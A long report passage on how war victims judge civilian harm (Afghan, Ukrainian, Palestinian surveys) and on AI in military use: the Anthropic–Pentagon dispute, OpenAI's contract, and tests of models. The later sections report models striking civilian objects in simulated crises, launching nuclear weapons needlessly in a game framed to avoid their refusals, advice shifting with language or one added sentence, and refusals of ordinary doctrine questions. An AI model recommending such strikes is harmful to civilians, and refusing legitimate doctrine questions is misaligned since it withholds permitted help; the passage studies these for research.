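Most people in the surveys so far were judging attacks on somebody else. Researchers have also questioned people in Afghanistan, Ukraine and the Palestinian territories who lost relatives or homes to the fighting. Many of them excuse some of the harm done to them, especially if they think it was unintended and unavoidable. They also care a great deal about which side did it, and suffering doesn't reliably make them want less force.

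### Eighty-seven interviews in Kabul

In 2015 Afghans who had fled to Kabul talked at length about attacks they attributed to the international coalition, meaning the NATO-led and US-led forces and the Afghan government troops who fought beside them. As Dill explains in *Supplementary Information about the Collection of Interview Data* (2019), the two camps where these people lived were too dangerous for a foreign researcher to enter, so a local partner asked elders there to suggest people to interview. Of the first 100 people, 13 dropped out of the study. Eleven turned out to blame the Taliban or a similar group for their injuries or losses, one was under 18, and one had fought for the Taliban.

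The remaining 87 came from the southern provinces of Helmand and Kandahar. Only 18 were women, because elders were less willing to approach them. Interviewers began with an open question about why the person had come to Kabul. They later asked whether the person blamed the attacker or anyone else, whether the coalition had intended the harm, and, if not, whether more care could have prevented it.

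Seventy people thought the coalition had harmed them by accident while attacking the Taliban or other fighters. Several quoted a saying that nobody hands out sweets in a war. Others explained that the Taliban had fired on troops from a family's house and that the troops had called in an air strike to defend themselves. Fourteen people thought the harm was deliberate. Some of them described the same sequence of events but saw the air strike as punishment for supposedly helping the Taliban.

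The table shows how these beliefs went with blame. It leaves out five people who were unsure.

| What the person believed about the harm | People | Put no blame on the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 14 | 0 |
| Unintended but avoidable | 51 | 14 (27%) |
| Unintended and unavoidable | 17 | 10 (59%) |

Six of the 14 who believed the harm was deliberate blamed the coalition alone, compared with two of the 70 who thought it was an accident. Blame differed greatly with these two beliefs, even among people who had been injured or bereaved. But the last row rests on only 17 people, and if three of them had answered differently, the 59% would have been 41%. We also can't tell from the interviews whether the belief or the blame came first. Someone who already distrusts foreign soldiers may find it easier to believe that they bombed a house on purpose, and people under an air strike have very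 little evidence of what the pilot intended.

Many who thought the harm was avoidable accepted the attack itself but objected to how the coalition carried it out. One person agreed that the Americans had been defending themselves but said, "They could have used a bomb with less fire." That is close to the legal duty to take precautions in choosing weapons. Others had heard that American pilots could see a needle on the ground, or tell a black chicken from a white one, and wondered why they couldn't recognise women and children. People seem to judge an army more harshly for killing civilians when they believe it can strike precisely.

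Proportionality played almost no part in these judgements. Most interviewees had never thought about what military value the attack on them had for the coalition. The question confused and sometimes upset people, and Dill stopped asking it after the first 45 of the reported interviews. Interviewees had no way of applying the rule, so they didn't necessarily reject it. In the same way, a family living above the command post in the apartment block can't know what the staff there are directing tonight.

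Some moral philosophers instead weigh the harm against the aim of the whole war. The interviews couldn't show whether this affected how people judged the attacks they had experienced, because nobody considered the coalition's aims fully legitimate. When asked in general terms, however, 69 of the 77 people who answered said it could be legitimate to kill civilians as a side effect of pursuing a legitimate aim. One of them said, "I would sacrifice my sons for peace, but their purpose is not peace." The question was hypothetical, and the answers set no limit on the number of deaths. But they depend on whether the war is worth fighting, which international humanitarian law deliberately leaves out.

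### Which side did it

Everyone in the Kabul study attributed the harm to the coalition, so the study can't show whether they would have judged the Taliban the same way. *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Imai and Blair, 2011) compared the two sides. In January and February 2011, local interviewers surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mostly Pashtun provinces where the Taliban were strong. The Taliban draw most of their members from the Pashtun ethnic group.

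Asking a villager there whether he supports the Taliban could endanger both him and the interviewer. The survey company had negotiated access with village elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders, and on average three other people were present at each interview. The researchers therefore used an endorsement experiment, which measures support without asking about it. The men heard a proposal to reform Afghanistan's prisons and said how strongly they agreed with it. A third were told that it came from the Taliban, a third that it came from "foreign forces", and the rest heard it with no source named.

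Each man heard a randomly chosen version, so the three groups should have had similar opinions about prisons. Any extra support for the proposal among the men who heard the Taliban's name therefore measures sympathy for the Taliban. Nobody listening could tell whether a particular man was reacting to the prisons or to the Taliban. The researchers did the same with three other reforms, on district elections, the election commission and corruption. Both sides had publicly backed all four, so the endorsements were believable.

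The interviewers asked directly about harm, which they defined as injury or damage to property. 37% of the men said that foreign forces had harmed them or their families in the previous year, and 33% said that the Taliban had.

Men who reported harm by foreign forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more. Men who reported harm by the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less, and did not support the foreign forces more. Harm by foreign forces moved men towards the Taliban by 0.42 standard deviations more than harm by the Taliban moved them towards the foreign forces, where a standard deviation measures the spread of the men's opinions about reform. The 95% confidence interval is 0.03 to 0.81, so the asymmetry is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

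Lyall and colleagues attribute this to intergroup bias. People tend to blame harm done by their own side on circumstances, and harm done by outsiders on the outsiders' character. In tribes that had sided with the Taliban, men whom the Taliban had harmed supported it more, if anything. The men also rated how often each side took precautions to spare civilians, from 0 for "never" to 3 for "always". The Taliban averaged 1.92 and the foreign forces 0.56, although the Taliban had killed an estimated 2,080 civilians in 2010 and the foreign forces 440.

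The researchers randomised the endorsements but couldn't randomise the harm. A man who already favours the Taliban may be quicker to blame foreigners for an explosion, even one caused by a Taliban bomb. When the researchers replaced the men's own reports with military records of violence near each village, they found no consistent link with attitudes. They think the men's reports are more complete, because the records leave out most property damage. That may be right, but the result would look much the same if loyalty influenced whom people held responsible. Either way, the attacker's identity matters a great deal to how people judge violence.

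Making amends also seems to matter. Foreign forces had approached some of the men they harmed, which villagers understood to mean offering compensation. Among these men, the harm had almost no net effect on support for either side. But the forces had approached only 16% of those they harmed, and were less likely to return to villages where they expected armed resistance, so these men may have been the easiest to win back. The Taliban had approached over 60% of the people they harmed. In Kabul, one man who had suspected a deliberate attack changed his mind after the coalition sent a delegation that seemed sorry.

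The two studies are harder to reconcile on the Taliban. In Kabul, 65 of the 70 people who thought the harm was unintended put at least part of the blame on the Taliban or another armed group, whereas in the villages harm by foreigners was associated with more support for the Taliban. This may be because the people in Kabul had fled there, while the villagers still lived among the insurgents. People can also blame the Taliban for starting a firefight and still prefer them to foreigners. In *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, Kolenda (2016), a former US commander in Afghanistan, writes that talking to village elders persuaded him that even lawful harm to civilians could badly damage the mission.

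### What Ukrainians would give up for independence

*At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon, 2024) examined whether Ukrainians would make concessions to Russia to save the lives of their own people. In a conjoint experiment in July 2022, 1,160 Ukrainians chose between pairs of strategies for the next three months of the war. The strategies differed in their outcomes for territory, political independence, civilian deaths, military deaths and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike. Most people rejected giving up territory or independence, regardless of the number of deaths or the nuclear risk.

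*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,580 people in the winter of 2024–25. Half saw the original version, and the other half saw strategies for a whole year, with up to 160,000 Ukrainian military deaths and up to a 45% risk of a nuclear strike. Answers hardly differed between the two versions, but they had softened a little since 2022.

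| Result | July 2022 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support of a Russian-controlled government, compared with full independence | −36 points | About −31 points |
| Effect on support of recognising Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian, compared with conceding nothing | −20 points | About −12 points |
| Rejected a Russian-controlled government whenever they could | 79% | 76–77% |
| Chose full territory when neither strategy involved a Russian-controlled government | 72% | 65% |

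When two strategies led to the same territorial and political result, people clearly preferred the one with fewer expected deaths. But when the results differed, higher casualties or nuclear risk changed support by less than six points.

Interaksyon's *Ukrainians are not willing to give up territory or sovereignty* calculates that it would take about 12 million extra civilian deaths to put people off as much as a Russian-controlled government did in 2022. This is not an estimate of how many deaths Ukrainians would accept. The largest number of civilian deaths in the experiment was 24,000, so the calculation mostly shows how little people reacted to the numbers they saw. Some may also have reasoned that occupation would kill people, given Russia's record in the areas it holds. The researchers accept this as a possible explanation but think it doesn't fully account for people's rejection of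 Russian control.

Other polls show less absolute views. A Gallup poll from late 2024, cited by Asia Times, found that 52% of Ukrainians wanted to negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible and 38% wanted to fight until victory, though people can want talks and still refuse the terms on offer. *Red lines versus negotiables* (Getmansky, Grushetsky and colleagues, 2025) presented Ukrainians with possible peace agreements that each included one randomly chosen concession. They would consider letting the separatist regions of Donbas vote on their status, but they would not recognise Crimea as Russian or promise to stay out of the European Union. Their views on territory therefore differed by region, and a question that bundles several regions together could make people look more rigid than they are.

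Experiencing the violence has affected Ukrainians' views in different ways. Dill and colleagues found that people more affected by the war were less opposed to concessions, though no more sensitive to casualties. Getmansky and colleagues found that in July 2022, people who had come under gunfire, sheltered from bombs or seen someone injured were sometimes more open to a deal, but by May 2023 support for a deal had fallen, especially among people who had lost relatives or friends. The Kennan Institute reports a similar change near the front line, where support for negotiating a complete ceasefire fell from 46% in July 2022 to 23% in April 2023. However, the second sample was smaller, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. *Russia's attacks on civilians strengthen Ukrainian resistance* describes surveys from the first weeks of the invasion, which found that people who had experienced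 attacks were no less motivated to resist.

All of this concerns what Ukrainians would bear to keep their independence. It doesn't show how many Russian civilians they would accept killing, or what they think of any particular strike.

### Palestinians and Israelis

The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, an independent institute in Ramallah, has repeatedly asked Palestinians about Hamas's decision to attack Israel on 7 October 2023. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostage. The table gives the percentage who supported the decision or called it correct. The figures come from The Irish Times' *West Bank/Gaza poll* (2023), The Algemeiner's *Majority of Palestinians Still Support Oct. 7 Massacre* and The Jewish Chronicle (2025).

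| Poll | West Bank | Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 82 | 57 |
| March 2024 | 71 | 71 |
| May 2025 | 59 | 37 |
| October 2025 | 59 | 44 |

Gazans have suffered far more from the war that followed. In the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research's *Public Opinion Poll No (96)* (2025), 72% said that a family member had been killed or injured. In three of the four polls, Gazans were clearly less supportive of the attack than people in the West Bank. Their suffering may explain the gap, but Gazans had also lived under Hamas's rule, and the gap disappeared in March 2024, in the middle of the war.

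Someone who calls the decision correct may not be approving the killing of civilians. In December 2023, 95% of Palestinians believed that Israel had committed war crimes in the war, and 17% believed that Hamas had. In October 2025, according to Daily Alert's *Poll* (2025), 86% said that Hamas had committed no atrocities against Israeli civilians. Many who endorsed the attack evidently did not believe it involved the crimes others condemn it for. Their answers are therefore little evidence of whether they accept noncombatant immunity. Like the Afghan villagers' ratings of Taliban precautions, they suggest that loyalty affects what people believe happened.

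More recently, Palestinians have become less convinced that force works. In Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research's *Public Opinion Poll No (97)* (2026), conducted in August, 27% called armed struggle the most effective way to gain a state, down from 41% ten months earlier, while 44% chose negotiations. Respondents split evenly over whether armed resistance had failed to protect Palestinians or end the occupation. The war's death toll may not explain the change. Support for Hamas fell over the same months, and Arab Center Washington DC's *Reading Palestinian Polls—and Misreading Palestinian Politics* casts doubt on the toll as the reason for that fall, since far fewer people were dying each day than before the ceasefire of October 2025. The article points instead to Hamas's new leader and the group's readiness to accept some form of disarmament. People can also stop believing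 that armed struggle works without thinking it was wrong.

Israelis have also suffered violence, both on 7 October and in years of rocket fire. Earlier studies that Getmansky and colleagues review found that exposure to such violence hardened Israelis' attitudes and made them more willing to vote for hawkish parties. There is less evidence on how Israelis have judged civilian deaths since the attack. Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026) covered the agreements to end the fighting in Gaza and Lebanon rather than how Israelis judge civilian deaths, and the Red Cross surveys of Israelis predate the attack.

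A fair comparison of Israeli and Palestinian opinion would ask both publics about the same acts, such as a rocket fired at a town and an air strike on a block of flats with a command post inside. It would be unfair to judge which public is more humane by comparing an Israeli answer about a ceasefire with a Palestinian answer about 7 October. A survey would also have to ask what each person believes happened, because so much of the disagreement is about facts.

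### Who is able to answer

All these studies leave out the dead, and most leave out other people whose views might differ. The Kabul interviewees had escaped, some up to seven years earlier, and had had time to rethink what happened. Elders suggested whom to interview, and people in the capital may have hesitated to condemn the forces defending it. Dill tried to reduce the pressure by promising anonymity, taking notes instead of recording, and later letting the Afghan translators conduct interviews without a foreigner present.

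The village survey covered only men. In one district of Helmand where a military operation was under way, many men refused to answer even the indirect questions. The conjoint experiments in Ukraine could not reach people under Russian occupation, who would know most about what Russian control is like.

In Gaza, interviewers spoke to people in shelters and in tents among the ruins of their homes. They interviewed 440 people there in October 2025, so the margin of error for Gaza alone is at least about five points, and the rise from 37% to 44% in support for the attack could be largely chance.

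Interviewing people during a war at least reduces the problem of memory. Getmansky and colleagues found that Ukrainians' accounts of the violence they had experienced matched media reports closely. The Afghan villagers' accounts matched military records poorly, perhaps because the two measured different things.

### Do victims want more restraint?

The Afghans in Kabul used something like the rules on distinction and precautions without having studied them, but they did not use proportionality as the law defines it. The Ukrainians, in a different setting, did not weigh deaths against gains either. Both groups cared about the purpose of the fighting, whether that was peace or independence. An AI system that told a bereaved Afghan that the justice of the war is irrelevant to the legality of the strike would be correct, but it would leave much of the person's question unanswered.

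The attacker's identity strongly influences how victims judge violence but doesn't fully determine it. In Kabul, 24 people harmed by a largely foreign coalition did not blame it at all.

Whether victims favour restraint depends on what restraint means. Some want the fighting to end. In Colombia, according to studies reviewed by Getmansky and colleagues, people harmed by the FARC rebels were more likely to support the 2016 peace agreement, and in Darfur some victims of extreme violence favoured compromise. Others, like many Ukrainians, want to fight on. This mixed evidence is another reason to doubt the Red Cross's suggestion that living through war makes people stricter.

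But people can want to fight on and also want attackers to take more care, and these studies give no evidence that people want less care taken with their own lives. A resident of the apartment block could insist on the ground raid and still want a particular side to win the war.

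## What norms of force do today's AI systems follow, and who set them?

The Pentagon and the AI companies that supply it spent much of 2026 arguing over who may limit the military use of AI. The disputed limits concern autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, not how many civilians an attack may kill, so a planner who asks about the apartment block gets an answer that depends largely on how a company trained its model. In published tests, such answers vary widely between models, and changing the language of the question or adding one sentence to it can make a mostly restrained model aggressive.

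### Company rules

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of control on Anthropic's commercial Claude models. Anthropic trains the models to follow human values and intentions. It runs safeguards that detect activity it considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Customers agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses.

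Anthropic already had different rules for national security customers before the dispute began, which is a mild form of localisation. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security work. Its monitoring software gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

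Which version of Claude a customer uses matters in practice. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the agency's work.

Other companies have loosened their rules for everyone. Drinkall writes that OpenAI, Google and Meta have quietly removed bans on military use from their policies since 2024. Dorsey and colleagues date Google's change to 2025, when it dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

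In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of the tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

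### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the military and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

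Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each exception. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous attacks, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk (legally, a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system). He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The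 court later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

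The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In late March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order to federal agencies and the designation under one of the laws, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026). On 8 April the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges thought that a possible financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war.

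Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair procedure and had gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. The government had first argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling, it no longer disputed that Anthropic lacks the access to do this, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

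A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk that allows the government to blacklist it.

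On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

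Only one of the two designations therefore still stands. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two limits were good. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and the Pentagon has been doing so. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other systems.

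### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the central clauses of its deal with the Pentagon. The military may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow without exceptions. OpenAI nevertheless says it shares Anthropic's two red lines and has a third on high-stakes automated decisions.

| | Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | OpenAI's agreement |
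|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, consistent with applicable laws |
| High-stakes decisions | No separate exception | No decisions for which the same rules require human approval |
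| Enforcement | By contract only, as Anthropic cannot see or alter how the military uses Claude | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its staff take part |

Anthropic's exceptions apply whatever the law allows, while OpenAI's clause on weapons applies only where another rule already requires human control. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control, the clause might stop prohibiting anything. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The contract does cite a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The ban mentions only "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could disagree with OpenAI's reading.

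OpenAI's stronger argument is that it can update its safeguards and check for violations, whereas Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon's word. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, which a cloud-only deal does not permit. This argument is sensible for a drone that has lost contact with its base, but less so for a weapon with a reliable data link.

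OpenAI claims that its deal has more guardrails than any earlier deal for classified work, including Anthropic's. According to a news report in the court record, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Anthropic's deal had firmer wording, but OpenAI has a better means of detecting violations.

On 2 March, after the deal, OpenAI announced a stricter surveillance clause that also covers tracking Americans through data bought from companies. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

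Neither company's limits protect the people in the apartment block. A planner who asks a model to compare the air strike with the raid, and then decides personally, is not using an autonomous weapon or watching Americans. Dorsey and colleagues call Anthropic's limits "quite minimal", partly because they may permit targeting systems that leave a human little real judgement to exercise. They also point out that the surveillance limit presumably doesn't protect foreigners. On civilian harm, both companies' public terms require only that the planner's use be "lawful".

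### Who should set the limits?

The first argument for letting an elected government set the limits is accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can legislate on autonomous weapons, but Amodei was not elected. If each supplier wrote its own limits, an army that bought from four companies could have four sets of rules, and any of those companies could change what the army may do by changing its policy.

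Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative policy institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain about what they can rely on. As an example, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their red lines. Anthropic was offering an exception to its policy, but an officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company's permission.

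The supplier's best argument is that it knows how its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, and were not "second-guessing" military expertise. On this view, the limit on autonomous weapons is the kind of safety warning any manufacturer might give. An army that disagrees can buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

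Suppliers can also argue that a government that promises to obey the law usually interprets that law itself, often in secret. The Pentagon maintains that no company should override its view of what is lawful. Dorsey and colleagues ask what should happen when a supplier interprets the law differently.

Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which is a weaker reason for the limits than the model's unreliability. A company has evidence about its model's errors that the army lacks, but it has no similar advantage in judging how a country should fight. A limit based on reliability should also end once the model becomes reliable, while one based on values could remain. The government's argument has a gap too, because the government is accountable to its own voters, and the people it bombs usually live elsewhere.

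In practice, one supplier's refusal protects people only if its rivals also refuse. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon's move to other systems suggests he was right that it could easily find such vendors.

### Strikes in simulated wars

Contracts specify what the military may use a model for, but reveal little about what the model will recommend. In 2025, Drinkall tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 by having them play nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models chose actions from a fixed list over many turns, while another model worked out the consequences.

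All three models attacked civilian objects, which breaks the rule of distinction however small the harm. The rate of these breaches ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, nearly four times the 0.90 chosen by Gemini, another ordinary commercial model.

Drinkall also gave strikes a score for simulated civilian casualties. He did not try to decide which strikes were excessive, which was probably wise given how much experts disagree about that. The average score was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the models, it rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This matters for planners who consult a model throughout a long crisis, because its advice may become less cautious over time.

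Ninety simulations is a small number to spread over three models and three regions. The models also choose from a list of actions the researcher writes, just as people in the Iran experiments responded to the options they were given. Drinkall presents the results as a demonstration of a method and says they don't predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

LLaMA's result still deserves attention because his review of US military projects includes Defense LLaMA, a version of LLaMA 3 that Scale AI adapted to draft courses of action. The adapted version may or may not be far more careful than the one he tested.

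### Nuclear advice in four languages

A model's advice can also change when the facts stay the same. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models from six providers on a strategy game in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. In the game, two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. The model advises Alpha, whose leaders expect to win. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons.

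Every game starts after the same nine rounds of escalation. The model then makes one decision, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). Launching destroys Beta and wins the game at no risk. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality.

Touchent varied how much Alpha needed the bomb. In one version Alpha is losing badly and can win only by launching, and in another the two countries are level. In the last, Alpha controls 55% of the resource to Beta's 10% and will win without launching. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model launched in this last version, with 30 runs for every combination of model and language.

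| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79 | 85 | 68 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 97 |

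Four models launched almost every time in every language, even though they had already won. The Claude models and Gemini Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English wherever there was room for a difference. When the two countries were level, Sonnet launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing, Opus launched in 90% of English runs and 43% of Japanese ones.

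Touchent emphasises that models were more restrained in Japanese, but his results also show models launching more often in some other languages than in English. Gemini Pro launched about half the time in English and every time in French and Portuguese. When the countries were evenly matched, Opus never launched in English but did so in 30% of Portuguese runs. A company that tested only in English would have missed both increases.

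To find out why language matters, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs of the gratuitous version when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, it launched in 80% of runs when it reasoned in English and 7% when it reasoned in Japanese. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Poor translation can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because the English prompt was the same in both cases.

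In the same experiment, Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs, and in 93% when an added sentence required it to think, reason and write its analysis in English. Touchent suggests that this instruction pushed the model towards strategic calculation. The sentence had no moral or military content, but it had a larger effect than switching the whole prompt from English to Japanese. Any army that writes standing instructions for a planning assistant could unintentionally change the assistant's advice in the same way.

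When Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often raised the harm a strike would do to people, which the prompt never mentioned. In the 30 English runs of the gratuitous version, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 where it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, and he accepts that the reasoning may not have caused the decision. He suggests that Japanese has a richer vocabulary for the suffering of atomic bomb survivors and that models absorb its associations from their training data. That is plausible, but he could not examine the models' training data.

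The French results don't support the idea that a model answers like a Japanese person in Japanese and like a French person in French. In French, Sonnet went from 40% to zero and Gemini Pro from 53% to 100%, whereas in the four-country survey experiment by Dill, Sagan and Valentino, the French and American publics were about equally willing to use nuclear weapons. This kind of variation follows no nation's opinion and nobody planned it, so it is quite different from deliberately adapting a system to a country.

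Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, especially Sonnet, refused when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A launch in the game may only reflect the prompt's instruction to win. The differences between languages are better evidence than the launch rates, because the game was the same in every language.

Language affects factual answers too. Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, how many people had died in particular air strikes in the Israeli-Palestinian and Turkish-Kurdish conflicts. Its estimates were about a third lower when they asked in the attacker's language than when they asked in the language of the people attacked. Both the study and the model are old, so current systems may do better, especially if they search for sources before answering. But a difference like this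 would directly affect judgements of proportionality, because people who asked in different languages would start from different death tolls even if they applied the same standard.

### Doctrine and refusals

ARMOR 2025, the multiple-choice test of US military rules by Johns and colleagues, counts every refusal as an error, whereas in the nuclear game a refusal would have looked like good judgement. Mistral 7B had the lowest score, at 81%. Even strong models did less well on questions involving the treatment of detainees or moral responsibility.

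The models rarely refused to answer, and their refusals varied by model and topic. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused some questions about when soldiers may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen 3 Next 80B, a Chinese model, refused questions about the law of neutrality, which Johns and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity about borders and sovereignty. DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine of the twelve categories, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none. The researchers had reviewed the questions to remove violent content, so real military requests might well produce more refusals.

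Whether these refusals are failures depends on the user. A planner who asks about the rules for detaining prisoners needs an answer, and a refusal could lead to abuse. A company might reasonably want its public chatbot to avoid some of the same subjects. The test counts all refusals as errors, so it applies the army's preference to models that companies built mainly for civilians.

The answer key is also American. This hardly matters on most points, because the basic rules are the same everywhere. But where governments disagree, as they do about reprisals, a test built from one country's manuals would mark that country's position as correct.

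A model can score well on this kind of test and still behave poorly in a simulation. GPT-4o shared the top score on ARMOR 2025, with 95.4%, but was also one of the three models that attacked civilian objects in Drinkall's crisis simulations. Recognising the correct rule among three options is much easier than applying it unprompted on the tenth turn of a simulated war. The two studies used different settings, so their results are not directly comparable, but a developer who checked only the multiple-choice score would have had little warning of this behaviour.

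### The systems that armies use

These studies all tested models that any customer could buy, and companies have since released newer ones. The oldest models in ARMOR 2025 date from the early years of ChatGPT, and even the Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.2 models in Touchent's experiment are no longer the latest. Newer models may handle a simulated crisis with more care, but we can't infer this from their greater ability, because a more capable model might also be better at finding the winning move.

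The Pentagon has begun to deploy AI models tuned for military use, and Claude Gov already had weaker safeguards than the commercial Claude. Armies can add their own instructions, maps and intelligence, and can have a human review each recommendation, a step none of the experiments included. The planner's system could be better or worse than the public models in these tests, and its norms could come from a military contractor as much as from the company that trained the original model.

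According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. For a question such as the strike on the apartment block, the result would depend on which people the testers chose, since the scholars and officers in the 2020 experiment disagreed on how many deaths to accept.

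## Should AI hold everyone to the same legal minimum?

A planning assistant needs a standard from outside the company that built it and the army that uses it. Otherwise its answers depend on who tested it and how someone worded the prompt. International humanitarian law (IHL) is the obvious candidate. The case for using it as a legal minimum is strong on whom an army may attack, but much weaker on whether ten deaths in the apartment block are too many, because states have never agreed on an answer that a developer could copy.

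### The case for a floor

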